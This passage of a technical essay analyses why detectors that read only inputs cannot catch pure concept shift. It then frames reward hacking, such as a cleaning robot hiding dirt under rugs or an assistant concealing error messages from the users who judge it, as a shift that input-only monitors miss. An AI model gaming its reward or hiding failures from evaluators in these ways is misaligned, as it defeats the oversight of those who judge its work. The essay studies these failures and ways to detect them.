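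| Dataset | Fall in accuracy under concept shift (points) | Concept shift | No shift | Prior shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 98.2 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| PACS | 96.7 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Camelyon17 | 91.3 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| Covertype | 87.2 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| Bank Marketing | 82.7 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Diabetes Readmission | 77.3 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Credit Default | 66.5 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.94 |
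| Adult Income | 64.9 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.98 |
| Folktables | 61.4 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.99 |
| UCI Heart | 52.2 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.76 |

On nine of the ten datasets, concept shift changed the AUROC by at most 0.03 from its no-shift value, while accuracy fell by 52 to 98 points. The exception was Covertype, where the way Nguyen and colleagues sampled the classes slightly changed the inputs as a side effect, and CALD responded to that change.

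Accuracy falls so far because the shift is extreme. With two classes, permuting the labels swaps them, so a model that was right 90 percent of the time is now right 10 percent of the time. Real concept shifts are usually milder, but the proof holds for shifts of any size.

The experiment used only two random seeds, and the baselines show how noisy it was. Without any shift the AUROC should be 0.5, but most baselines were between 0.54 and 0.61. For UCI Heart it was 0.88, which Nguyen and colleagues attribute to a quirk in how they split the data. The noise doesn't matter much for concept shift, since the result is already proved. The experiment is best read as a check that the detector uses only inputs.

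On most of these datasets, CALD missed concept shift, which severely reduced accuracy, but detected prior shift, which barely affected it. Its AUROC for prior shift was at least 0.92 on seven datasets. Changing the class frequencies changes P(x) if the classes have different input distributions. In Bank Marketing and Diabetes Readmission, the inputs of the classes overlap heavily, so even a large change in class frequencies hardly changed P(x), and CALD missed the shift.

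### The lemma behind the experiment

Nguyen and colleagues describe the concept shift result as an instance of the "impossibility" in one of their lemmas. The lemma is correct, but it isn't an impossibility result. It is an identity for the fall in accuracy between a training distribution p₀ and a deployment distribution p₁:

fall in accuracy = Σ p₀(x,y) × [r(x,y) − 1] × ℓ(x,y).

Here ℓ(x,y) is 1 if the classifier gets the case wrong and 0 otherwise, and r(x,y) is p₁(x,y)/p₀(x,y). The sum therefore counts only the cases the classifier gets wrong, and accuracy falls if they become more common.

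The clinic's fever classifier makes two kinds of mistake. Patients with a fever but no infection make up 10 percent of the training data, and patients with an infection but no fever make up 5 percent. With the stricter laboratory, the first group grows to 15 percent and the second stays at 5. The ratios of new share to old are 1.5 and 1, so accuracy falls by 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.05, from 85 to 80 percent.

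The lemma doesn't mention detectors. To connect it with them, we can split the ratio into two factors:

r(x,y) = [p₁(x)/p₀(x)] × [p₁(y|x)/p₀(y|x)].

We can estimate the first factor, the importance weight, from inputs alone, but estimating the second requires deployment labels. Under pure concept shift the first factor is 1 everywhere, so the whole fall in accuracy comes from the second.

The lemma also assumes that every combination of input and label that occurs in deployment can occur in training. If an input fully determines its label, permuting the labels creates combinations that never occurred in training, so the ratio is undefined. The proof from the distribution of the score doesn't need this assumption, so it covers this case too.

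Nguyen and colleagues illustrate the lemma with two shifts of equal total variation distance, one moving inputs towards the region where the classifier makes mistakes and the other moving them away from it. They state that CALD's anchor loss is the same in both cases, but the inputs differ, so the losses need not be equal. The stronger claim, that the detector must respond alike to a harmful and a harmless shift, requires two deployments with the same P(x).

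Nguyen and colleagues tried to reduce false alarms by also requiring that the model's average confidence had fallen. With TabPFN, the average rate of correct silence on benign shifts rose from 50 to 83 percent, while the average detection rate on harmful ones fell only from 80 to 77 percent. This is an improvement for shifts that lower the model's confidence. But confidence is also computed from inputs, so it can't reveal a change in P(y|x) alone. Nguyen and colleagues warn that an overconfident model would suppress true alarms, and they list concept shift as outside CALD's scope.

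### Methods said to track P(y|x) without labels

Several older methods aim to detect concept drift from unlabelled data. Sethi and Kantardzic (2017) make one of the more explicit claims in *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data*, where they say that their method can "vicariously track changes to P(Y|X)".

The method, MD3, monitors the share of inputs in the region where the classifier is uncertain. For a linear support vector machine, which separates two classes with a flat boundary w·x + b = 0, this region is the margin around the boundary, where |w·x + b| ≤ 1. For an ensemble of classifiers, it is where the average probabilities of the two classes differ by at most 0.5. If this share changes by more than a set amount, MD3 requests labels to check whether accuracy has fallen.

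Detectors that track the share of inputs in the margin are based on the idea that changes near the boundary are more likely to matter. But the classifier's parameters w and b are fixed after training, so whether an input falls in the margin depends only on x. If P(x) stays the same, so does the expected share of inputs in the margin.

MD3 nevertheless did well in Sethi and Kantardzic's experiments. They took six static datasets and created a drift halfway through each by rotating values among some of the features for one of the two classes, so that each of those features took the value of another. When they did this to the most informative quarter of the features, MD3 detected the drift in all six datasets, with a false alarm in only one. When they did it to the least informative quarter, which hardly affected accuracy, MD3 raised no alarms, while a method that compares raw feature distributions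 raised at least one in every dataset.

This is good evidence that MD3 can ignore irrelevant changes in the inputs, but it isn't evidence that MD3 can detect a change in P(y|x) alone, because rotating the features of one class also changes P(x).

MD3 can also miss shifts that do change P(x). In one synthetic test, Sethi and Kantardzic moved all the features drastically, and the error rate rose by 50 points. The share of inputs in the margin changed by only 5 points for the support vector machine and not at all for an ensemble, because the shifted inputs lay far from the boundary. Sethi and Kantardzic consider such shifts rare and better left to novelty detectors.

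Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *STUDD*, use two models. The teacher is the classifier in use, and the student learns to imitate the teacher's predictions on the training inputs. In deployment, STUDD raises an alarm if the two begin to disagree more often, in the hope that drift will disturb the imitation. But both predictions depend only on x, so the rate of disagreement can change only if P(x) does. Cerqueira and colleagues acknowledge that without labels they are "restricted to use p(X)".

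The STUDD paper reports results on 19 data streams using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when predictions agree with the true labels no more than chance would and 1 when they agree perfectly. On a stream of insect recordings with an abrupt change in the features, a classifier retrained after STUDD's alarms scored 0.79, the same as one retrained after alarms from a detector that had every label. A classifier that was never retrained scored 0.56.

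On a stream of bicycle rentals, STUDD never raised an alarm, so the classifier was never retrained. The classifier scored 0.02, compared with 0.31 when a detector had every label. The inputs had probably changed too, so this isn't a clear case of pure concept shift. A method that tests each feature separately raised so many alarms that it retrained almost continuously, and it scored 0.33. STUDD may have missed a change in the inputs that didn't affect how well its student model imitated the classifier.

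CALD belongs to a third family of detectors, which deliberately look for disagreement between models. Nguyen and colleagues describe an earlier member, Detectron, which trains a small ensemble to disagree with the original classifier on the deployment batch and raises an alarm if the ensemble can do so too easily. The only labels these methods use come from training. Mougan Navarro instead compares explanations, which are numbers that measure how much each feature contributed to a prediction. For a fixed model, these are also computed from the input. All of these methods can be useful when P(x) changes along with P(y|x), but they have no power to detect a change in P(y|x) alone.

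### Do P(x) and P(y|x) usually change together?

Despite the proof, these methods could still be useful if pure concept shift is rare, and there is some reason to think it is. A change in what a class looks like usually changes P(x), as the new strain did. Tian and colleagues argued that for images, P(x) rarely stays exactly the same when P(y|x) changes. In spam filtering and other security applications, attackers have to change their messages to get past the filter. On four datasets of this kind, classifiers retrained after MD3's alarms came within about 3 points of the accuracy achieved with full labels, though MD3 used labels for only 5 to 19 percent of the examples.

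If the inputs and their relationship to the labels change together in some application, an alarm is useful evidence that accuracy has fallen, even though the detector reads only inputs. Suppose accuracy falls badly in one month out of ten, and past records show an alarm in 80 percent of the bad months and 20 percent of the others. The chance that a month is bad is then about 31 percent after an alarm and about 3 percent without one.

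But the 80 and 20 percent came from months with labels. Unlabelled inputs can't show how often the two change together, so the defence depends on labelled evidence. It also assumes that future changes will resemble past ones. If the laboratory now raises its threshold, the alarm will be no more likely to sound that month than in an ordinary month, and the 3 percent will be far too low.

Rule changes are the clearest exception to the defence. When doctors lower the blood pressure threshold for hypertension, their patients' blood pressure doesn't change that day. An omitted variable can also change without affecting the recorded inputs much.

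How much the inputs change can also be a poor guide to how much the shift harms accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues examined four datasets where the shift changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and in one of them accuracy rose. A standard two-sample test based on the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the distance between distributions, separated the shifted batches from the familiar ones with an AUROC of 1.000 on all four.

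Larger batches don't solve this. If a harmful concept shift changes P(x) only slightly, a detector given a large enough batch will find the change, but it will also flag equally slight but harmless changes, which may be far more common. Whether P(x) and P(y|x) change together therefore has to be tested for each application. Where labelled records show that they do, an input-only detector is a reasonable first check because it needs no new labels.

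### Related impossibility theorems

Two well-known papers prove that tasks other than detecting concept shift are impossible without the right data, and their proofs also compare situations that look the same to the learner.

Ben-David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, study how to learn a good classifier for deployment from labelled training data and unlabelled deployment inputs. They consider three assumptions:

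- The two distributions of inputs are similar, as measured using the kind of classifier the learner can choose.
- Some single classifier of that kind has a low error in both training and deployment.
- P(y|x) is the same in both, as in covariate shift.

"Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation" (Ben-David et al., 2010) studies three assumptions: the training and deployment inputs have similar distributions, some classifier in the hypothesis class has low error on both, and the probability of each label given the input is the same in both. The paper proves that if we drop either of the first two assumptions, the remaining two don't guarantee that any learning method can succeed without deployment labels.

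An example shows why the second assumption matters. Suppose the training inputs are the even numbers up to 1,000, all labelled 1, and the deployment inputs are the odd numbers. The learner can choose only classifiers that split the number line at one point, and these can barely distinguish the even numbers from the odd ones. The odd numbers could all be labelled 1 or all be labelled 0. Either way, P(y|x) is the same in training and deployment, because no number occurs in both. The learner receives the same data in both cases, so its error rates in the two cases add up to 100 percent, and in at least one of them it is wrong at least half the time.

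This result is stronger than the one about pure concept shift in one respect, because learning can fail even if P(y|x) never changes. But it is about learning a classifier, whereas the proof above is about raising an alarm, which might seem easier. In the example, a detector could easily detect that all the inputs are now odd, but not whether this was harmful.

A different paper from the same year, *A theory of learning from different domains* by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, gives an upper bound on a classifier's error in deployment:

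deployment error ≤ training error + ½ × (distance between the input distributions) + λ,

where λ is the lowest total error, in training plus deployment, that any single available classifier can achieve. Under pure concept shift the distance is zero. Any increase in the error has to be covered by λ, which we can't calculate without deployment labels.

*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) studies detectors for new classes. The learner gets labelled examples of only the known classes, and must learn to label those classes and reject everything else. Fang and colleagues call the task learnable if, for any new inputs within a permitted range, the learner's performance approaches that of the best available detector as the training data grows. They prove that the task is not learnable in several settings, including ones where known and new classes can produce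 the same inputs.

Suppose a blurred photograph could show a dog or a fox. The best detector rejects such photographs if they often show foxes in deployment, and accepts them as dogs if they rarely do. The training data contains no foxes, so it is the same in both cases, and the learner cannot determine which detector to choose, however much data it has. Fang and colleagues also identify settings where the task is learnable, including some where known and new classes never overlap.

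The missing information is different in the two problems. Fang and colleagues' learner has no information about what the novel inputs will look like, so some photographs of foxes would help. The clinic could know the distribution of its deployment inputs perfectly and still be unable to detect the stricter laboratory until the first test results came back.

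## What kind of shift a failing proxy reward is

In the clinic example, the input was whether a patient had a fever and the label was whether they had an infection. For a proxy reward, the natural label is the intended value. It is less obvious what to use as the input, and the kind of shift depends on that choice.

Suppose the cleaning robot earns reward for each room in which its camera detects no dirt. Before optimisation, the camera detects no dirt in 60 percent of the rooms the robot has visited. The dirt is really gone in 95 percent of those rooms, and the robot has covered it in the rest. After optimisation, the camera detects no dirt in 90 percent of rooms. This could happen in two ways. In world A, the robot has got better at cleaning, and the dirt is still gone in 95 percent of the rooms that look clean. In world B, it has learned to cover dirt, and the dirt is gone in only 30 percent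 of the rooms that look clean.

| Share of rooms | Before | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirt gone | 57% | 85.5% | 27% |
| Dirt covered | 3% | 4.5% | 63% |
| Dirt visible | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Camera sees no dirt | 60% | 90% | 90% |
| Dirt gone, among rooms that look clean | 95% | 95% | 30% |

The proxy reward rises equally in both worlds, but true success rises from 57 to 85.5 percent in world A and falls to 27 percent in world B. The camera readings have the same distribution in both, so a detector that uses only those readings is equally likely to raise an alarm in either world. It may well raise one, since a rise from 60 to 90 percent is large, but we could not tell from the alarm whether the robot had improved.

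### The full state or the camera reading

The input x can be the full state, meaning everything about the room that matters to the designer, including what is under the rug. If the designer's aim stays the same, each full state has a fixed intended value y. Optimisation changes how often each state occurs, so P(x) changes while P(y|x) does not, which is covariate shift. The proxy reward was already wrong about covered dirt before optimisation, but that error was rare and the robot has made it common.

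Another choice for x is the reward features, which for this robot means the camera reading. In world B, the chance that a clean-looking room is actually clean falls from 95 to 30 percent. P(y|x) has changed, so this is concept shift. The omitted variable is whether the robot covered the dirt.

The camera also sees dirt less often than before, so this is not pure concept shift. If the robot first learned to clean well, as in world A, and later switched to covering dirt because that is less work, the later change would be pure concept shift. The camera would see no dirt in 90 percent of rooms both before and after the switch, but the true success rate would fall from 85.5 to 27 percent.

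The designer's aim can also change, for example from wanting floors free of dirt to wanting them disinfected as well. A room in the same state is now worth less, so this is concept shift whether the input is the full state or the camera reading. It resembles the case of the laboratory that raised its threshold, since the rooms and the robot can stay the same.

A proxy can also fail without omitting anything. Suppose a heating system earns one point per degree, because people in a cold room like it warmer. Their comfort rises up to about 21 degrees and then falls. Optimisation pushes the temperature to 30 degrees, where the reward is high and comfort is low. Comfort still depends on temperature in the same way, so this is covariate shift even with the reward feature as the only input. A detector that monitors temperature would register the change immediately. A failing proxy reward is therefore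 a case of concept shift only when the input leaves out something that affects the intended value, or when the aim itself changes.

### The case for covariate shift

Most formal accounts of reward hacking define both rewards as fixed functions of the state and action. Laidlaw and colleagues write a policy's average reward as

Σ μ(s,a) R(s,a),

where the occupancy measure μ(s,a) is how often the policy is in state s and takes action a, with later steps usually counting less. The same formula gives the average proxy reward and the average true reward, with a different R for each. When the policy changes, μ changes and both functions stay the same.

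*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* uses the same structure to measure misalignment. Its measure is the absolute gap between the proxy and true reward, averaged over the state-action pairs the policy visits. If a clean room is worth 1 and any other room 0, the gap for the cleaning robot is 1 in a room with covered dirt and 0 everywhere else. The average gap rises from 0.03 before optimisation to 0.63 in world B, although the gap for any particular room does not change.

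This also helps explain why a designer might choose a flawed proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that people who write a reward by hand usually "imagine a distribution of behavior" and choose a reward that captures their aim under that distribution. Someone who pictures a robot vacuuming may never consider what the camera would show if the robot covered the dirt with a rug instead. The paper's definition of a proxy allows for this, because it lets the proxy and true rewards differ by any amount where the base policy rarely or never goes.

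Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking relies on a correlation, which for the robot is between a dirt-free image and the dirt being gone. This correlation is 0.94 before optimisation and falls to 0.20 in world B. It also falls in world A, to 0.81, even though a room that looks clean is as likely to be clean as before. When 90 percent of the readings are the same, their reduced variation alone can lower the correlation. A falling correlation is therefore weak evidence of concept shift. Since the definition also requires true reward to fall below the base policy's, world B counts as reward hacking and world A does not.

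A related idea is goal misgeneralization, where a policy stays competent in new situations but behaves as if it had a different goal from the intended one. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mouse searching mazes for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner. The true goal is to reach the cheese, and a proxy goal is to reach the corner. In most training mazes, the same route achieves both goals.

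"Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret" calls a level, such as one maze, "non-distinguishing" if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. A level is "distinguishing" if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls short on the true goal by more than a constant C. In a proxy-distinguishing distribution shift, distinguishing levels make up a share α of training and a larger share β of deployment. Both goals stay fixed, and only the distribution of levels changes. The paper's main analysis assumes that the policy observes the level, so the level is part of the input and this is covariate shift.

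They prove that such a shift can do great harm even if the policy is nearly optimal in training. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, training accepts any policy within 0.01 of the best average return, and 1 percent of training levels are distinguishing. A policy that pursues the proxy goal everywhere loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level and nothing on the rest, so its average loss is at most 0.01 and training may accept it. If 90 percent of deployment levels are distinguishing and C is 0.5, some such policy falls short of the best average return in deployment by more than 0.45.

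However, the result concerns a different failure from the cleaning robot's. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that training provides a reliable reward for the true goal, even in distinguishing levels. The designer's reward is correct, and the "proxy goal" is a goal the policy behaves as if it had learned. They note that in practice the reward may be wrong in exactly these unusual situations.

The source of the shift also differs. In a room with nothing to hide dirt under, the robot may have to clean to get a dirt-free image. Moving it from such rooms to furnished ones is close to a proxy-distinguishing shift. In world B, the rooms can stay the same while the robot changes what it does in them. The paper supports the covariate reading by showing how two fixed goals can agree in training and diverge in deployment, but it does not show that designed rewards usually fail this way.

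### How far a small error can grow

The covariate reading is most developed for rewards learned from human judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a language model's responses, and a reward model learns from these comparisons to score new responses. As the language model trains to get high scores, it produces responses unlike those that people compared.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls this mismatch "the alignment analogue of covariate shift". *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) similarly says that a reward model can predict well on the responses it was trained on and still be a poor guide to the optimised policy's responses.

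Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, put a limit on how much damage this mismatch can do. They define the reward model's error for a given prompt and response as its score minus the true reward, with both between 0 and 1. This error is a fixed function, and only the distribution of prompts and responses changes. They prove that

|average score − average true reward| ≤ C √L.

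Here L is the mean squared error on the reward model's training distribution, and the averages are over the new distribution. The coverage coefficient C measures how far the new distribution has moved from the old one. (It is unrelated to the constant C for levels.) Its square is the sum of

(new probability)² / (old probability)

over all cases. C is 1 if nothing has changed, and it grows quickly when cases that used to be rare become common.

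The same inequality applies to the cleaning robot. There are three kinds of rooms, where the dirt is gone, covered or visible. In world B,

C² = 0.27²/0.57 + 0.63²/0.03 + 0.10²/0.40 ≈ 13.4,

so C is about 3.66. The camera was wrong in 3 percent of rooms before optimisation, so L is 0.03 and √L is about 0.173. The bound is 3.66 × 0.173 ≈ 0.634. The actual difference is 0.90 − 0.27 = 0.63, so the bound is almost exact. It is so close because nearly all of the increase is in the rooms where the camera is wrong, which is the worst case.

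A low error before optimisation therefore gives little reassurance if a policy can make the cases where the error occurs more common. The bound also requires that every case in the new distribution had some chance of occurring in the old one. If the robot had never covered dirt before optimisation, C would be infinite and there would be no bound.

Tang and colleagues show that C is at most the product of two factors, one for a change in the prompts and one for a change in the policy's responses. For the robot, a change in the prompts corresponds to moving it to different rooms, and a change in the responses corresponds to its behaving differently in the same rooms. When the input is the full state, both changes are covariate shift.

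Some practical evidence supports treating the failure of a learned reward as covariate shift. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains the reward model with importance weights as the policy changes, and reports significantly better results than baseline methods on summarisation and chatbot tasks. Importance weighting corrects for covariate shift, so these results suggest that a changed input distribution was at least part of the problem.

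But a reward model usually reads the whole prompt and response, which may include most of what its judges care about. The robot's camera leaves out something essential. If we calculate C from the camera readings alone, we get

C² = 0.9²/0.6 + 0.1²/0.4 ≈ 1.38

in both worlds, which gives a bound of about 0.20. This holds in world A, where the difference is 0.045, but is far too low in world B, where it is 0.63. Tang and colleagues' proof requires the error to be a fixed function of the input, and the camera's error also depends on what is under the rug.

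### The case for concept shift

The full state is easy to define in a simulation, but in an actual building, the reward and any detector can use only a set of measurements. How those measurements relate to the intended value may depend on the policy.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) studies this problem in RLHF. In one of its examples, an AI assistant installs software and can hide error messages from the user who judges its work. The assistant has access to the full state but the user doesn't, so when no error message appears, the user can't tell whether the assistant hid one. If users judge such cases optimistically, training rewards the assistant for hiding errors.

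We can model the evaluator as having a belief about the state given what they observe. Suppose the evaluator judges the cleaning robot from its camera images and believes, from experience before optimisation, that a dirt-free image means a 95 percent chance of a clean room. After optimisation, 90 percent of images are dirt-free, so the evaluator expects 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5 percent of rooms to be clean. That is correct in world A but 58.5 percentage points too high in world B.

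An evaluator who knew the policy in world B would instead give a dirt-free image a 30 percent chance of showing a clean room, and would correctly expect 0.90 × 0.30 = 27 percent of rooms to be clean. Lang and colleagues find that the gap between estimated and true value disappears when an evaluator knows the exact policy and reasons perfectly about its consequences, though they call this case unrealistic. The case still shows that the correct value for a dirt-free image depends on the policy, which is what concept shift means here.

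In general, when feedback comes from partial observations, training can favour policies that look better than they are, policies that sacrifice real value to look good, or both. This can happen even when the evaluator is careful. For example, a person watching a robot may have a belief that was accurate for the old policy but that the new policy makes wrong.

With the camera reading as input, more than P(y|x) changes. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) considers an unobserved variable that affects both the input and the label. If its distribution changes, P(x), P(y), P(x|y) and P(y|x) can all change, even though the joint distribution of input and label stays the same for each value of the unobserved variable.

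For the robot, let the unobserved variable be whether it cleaned the dirt, covered it or left it. Each action has a fixed result. Cleaning removes the dirt and gives a dirt-free image, covering gives the same image but leaves the dirt, and leaving it gives an image of dirt. From before optimisation to world B, the robot merely changes how often it does each. Yet all four distributions change:

| | Before | World B |
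|---|---|---|
| Room looks clean | 60% | 90% |
| Dirt gone | 57% | 27% |
| Room looks clean, if the dirt remains | 7% | 86% |
| Dirt gone, if the room looks clean | 95% | 30% |

The corrections for covariate shift and prior shift would both fail with the camera reading alone, because P(y|x) and P(x|y) both change.

### Gaming a measure and improving the outcome

Research on strategic classification helps explain why the old relation holds in world A but not in world B. This field studies people who change their features to get a better decision from a classifier, for example when applying for a loan. *Causal Strategic Classification* (Horowitz and Rosenfeld, 2023) distinguishes features that affect the true outcome from features that are only correlated with it.

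Suppose a lender finds that people with steady savings tend to repay loans. If saving makes people better able to repay, an applicant who starts saving becomes more likely to repay. But if an applicant borrows money from a friend for a day to raise their bank balance, their ability to repay does not change. Horowitz and Rosenfeld show that when a classifier uses only causal features, and these are independent of the unobserved causes, a strategic response changes P(x) but not P(y|x). When the classifier uses only features that don't affect the outcome, both can change.

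The camera reading is also only correlated with success. Cleaning changes the reading by removing dirt, while covering changes the reading and leaves the dirt in place. World A is therefore like the applicant who starts saving, and world B is partly like the one who borrows for a day.

In the case where gaming has no effect on the outcome, Horowitz and Rosenfeld's formula for the new P(y|x) is an average of the old probabilities for all the cases that now have input x. Suppose the robot goes on cleaning as before, but also covers the dirt in 30 of every 40 rooms where it used to leave dirt visible. Out of 100 rooms, 90 now look clean. Of these, 60 looked clean already, with a 95 percent chance of being clean, and 30 did not, with no chance of being clean. The new probability is

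(60/90) × 0.95 + (30/90) × 0 ≈ 0.63.

This is a large concept shift, but true success stays at 57 percent. By Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, it is not reward hacking, because the robot does no worse than before. For true success to fall to 30 percent, as in world B, the robot must also cover dirt that it used to clean, which it does in 30 of 100 rooms.

Concept shift is therefore distinct from harm here, since the camera can become much less informative without any fall in true success. World B is harmful because covering dirt replaces cleaning it.

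### Recording whether dirt was covered

If the detector also reads whether the robot covered dirt, it can tell the two worlds apart. The share of rooms with covered dirt rises from 3 to 63 percent in world B, but only to 4.5 percent in world A.

Suppose a monitor checks 20 rooms at a time and raises an alarm if the robot has covered dirt in at least three. About 2 percent of batches would set off the alarm before optimisation, compared with about 6 percent in world A and almost all in world B.

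If the input includes both the camera reading and the record of any covered dirt, its relation to intended value is also fixed. A room is clean if it looks clean and has no covered dirt. The failure is therefore covariate shift, and a detector that looks only at inputs can find it.

Osei (2026) gives a simulated version in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*. A robot moves around a grid of 25 cells that contains four pieces of dirt and a bin. It can carry dirt to the bin or cover it with a rug. The proxy reward comes from a sensor that counts both empty and covered cells as clean. The true reward counts only dirt that reaches the bin.

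Osei first compared two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. One covered dirt wherever it found it, and the other carried dirt to the bin. Their final sensor scores were almost the same (24.0 and 23.9), but the first policy delivered no dirt, while the second delivered an average of 3.6 pieces. A network trained on one layout with only the sensor's reward also learned to cover dirt. It ended with a score of 23 and delivered nothing.

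In this environment, there is an exact relation between the two rewards:

rise in sensor score = dirt delivered + dirt covered + dirt still being carried at the end.

The sensor score starts at 20. Under the policy that covers dirt, it rises by 4, all from covered dirt. Under the policy that delivers dirt, it rises by 3.9 on average, with 3.6 from pieces delivered and 0.3 from pieces still being carried. We can't calculate how much dirt was delivered from the sensor score alone, but we can for any policy if we also record how many pieces are covered and how many are being carried.

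The network's input shows which cells are covered, but the sensor's score does not. A detector connected to that input could have counted the rugs. A policy, its reward and a detector can all receive different inputs, so information that exists somewhere in the system may not reach the detector.

Osei's relation is exact because the example allows only three ways to remove dirt from the sensor's view. But a real robot could also do things that a record of covered dirt wouldn't reveal. It might shut off its camera or, as Amodei and colleagues also suggest, hide from people so that they can't tell it about new kinds of mess.

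A less precise record may also leave some of the concept shift in place. Suppose the detector registers whether a room has a rug but not what is under it. Before optimisation, 3 percent of rooms have a rug over dirt and 12 percent have one over clean floor. A room that looks clean and has a rug therefore has a 12/15, or 80 percent, chance of being clean. In world B, 63 percent of rooms have a rug over dirt, and suppose 12 percent still have one over clean floor. The chance is now 12/75, or 16 percent. The detector would register the extra rugs, but P(y|x) has still changed.

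*Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (2022) proves a more general result for data with missing values. Adding a variable that records which values are missing turns the shift into covariate shift if the missingness is independent of the other inputs or depends only on inputs that are always observed. Covered dirt is like a missing value, but the robot covers a spot because it is dirty, so the missingness depends on the missing value itself. The result therefore doesn't guarantee that recording the rugs is enough to turn this shift into covariate shift.

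A record of covered dirt is enough for the covariate reading, but only because it is almost a label. A sensor that could reliably find dirt under rugs would also make a better reward than the camera. The covariate reading is therefore most useful when someone can identify the omitted variable and it is practical to measure.

### Five sources of shift in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has its own ways of classifying shift, and they do not all count world B as one. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, start from a single step of interaction. The environment is in state s, the agent receives observation o and takes action a, and this leads to a next state s′ and a reward r. They write the joint distribution as

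p(s) p(o|s) p(a|s,o) p(s′|s,a) p(r|s,a,s′).

A distributional shift is a change in this distribution for given policy parameters. It can come from five components:

- The initial-state distribution, such as which rooms the robot starts in.
- The observation mechanism, such as the resolution of its camera.
- The policy implementation, such as the numerical precision of the hardware that runs the trained policy.
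- The transition dynamics, such as how much dirt the vacuum picks up.
- The reward mechanism, such as the number of points for a dirt-free image.

Ordinary learning is not a shift in this sense. When training changes a policy's parameters, the policy may visit different states, but the rules that generate the interaction stay the same. Wibowo and colleagues keep the policy, whose robustness they are testing, separate from the changes they test it against. In their example, obstacles move one cell at every step. The observations keep changing, but there is no shift because the rule is constant. If the obstacles start moving two cells at a time, the transition dynamics have shifted.

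In their scheme, no shift occurs when the robot learns to cover dirt. A rug hides dirt from the camera just as it did before, and an image showing no dirt earns the same reward. Only the robot's choice has changed. Tang and colleagues would count the same kind of change as a shift, because they study a reward model that learned from one set of responses and must now score another, so its inputs have changed even if the environment works as before.

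The following table compares the scheme under the two choices of input. The last three rows describe the moment of the change, before the robot's behaviour has adapted to it.

| Change | Wibowo and colleagues | Full state of the room as input | Camera reading as input |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot learns to cover dirt | No shift | Covariate shift | Concept shift |
| The robot moves to a building where people have swept dirt under the rugs | Initial-state distribution | Covariate shift | Concept shift |
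| A new camera misses fine dust | Observation and reward mechanisms | No shift | Concept shift |
| A programmer doubles the reward for a dirt-free image | Reward mechanism | No shift | No shift |
| The designer starts to want disinfected floors | No shift | Concept shift | Concept shift |

The new camera affects two components because the robot's reward is calculated from its images. The last two rows show why a change in the reward mechanism differs from a change in how the reward relates to the designer's intent. Doubling the reward changes p(r|s,a,s′), but a dirt-free image is still as good a sign of a clean room. When the designer starts to want disinfected floors, the reward stays the same but no longer matches what the designer wants. Wibowo and colleagues' distribution can't represent this change because it has no variable for intended value.

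Another experiment changed the reward during training. Three algorithms, DQN, A2C and PPO, learned to reach a target in a 30 × 30 grid with obstacles. After 250 episodes, the reward for reaching the target and the penalty for hitting an obstacle each fell from 10 to 1, and the penalty for movement rose from 0.0001 to 0.1. Training continued for another 150 episodes. The average success rate fell from 96 to 75 percent for DQN, from 81 to 63 percent for A2C, and from 73 to 68 percent for PPO.

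The intended outcome stayed the same, so this experiment tests a change in how the reward is generated. That change may also have weakened the reward's relation to the outcome, since the total penalty for eleven moves now exceeds the reward for reaching the target. The experiment was not designed to separate these two effects.

### The mirrored camera

Wibowo and colleagues also describe a shift that cannot be detected from the observations alone. An agent starts on the left with probability 0.7 and on the right with probability 0.3, and its camera shows the correct side. Later, the two probabilities are swapped, and the camera swaps left and right in its image, so it still shows the agent on the left with probability 0.7.

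| Actual side | Side the camera shows | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 0.7 | 0 |
| Left | Right | 0 | 0.3 |
| Right | Right | 0.3 | 0 |
| Right | Left | 0 | 0.7 |

The camera shows "left" with probability 0.7 both before and after the two changes. Either change alone would have lowered this to 0.3, but together they cancel out. If we take the image as the input and the actual side as the label, this is pure concept shift. An image of the left side used to mean the agent was on the left, and now it always means the agent is on the right.

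Wibowo and colleagues count this example as a shift because two components of the environment have changed. No component changes in the move from world A to world B. But a detector that reads only the images faces the same problem in both cases, because the distribution of the images stays the same while their meaning changes.

Wibowo and colleagues note that the agent may discover the mirrored camera once it moves. If it steps left and the image moves right, something is wrong. This works because the action and the resulting image together contain more information than a single image. They leave open the general problem of identifying from such data which component has changed.

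## What can expose or limit a failing proxy reward

The cleaning robot's camera detects no dirt in 90 percent of rooms, whether the robot has become better at cleaning (world A) or has learned to cover dirt (world B). We can't tell the two apart from the camera readings alone, and the most direct way to get the missing information is to look under the rugs.

### Checking outcomes

Suppose an inspector picks five rooms at random from those that look clean to the camera, and checks each one thoroughly. Each check supplies a label. In world A, 95 percent of clean-looking rooms are really clean, the same as before optimisation. In world B, only 30 percent are. If the inspector raises an alarm when three or fewer of the five rooms are clean, the false-alarm rate is

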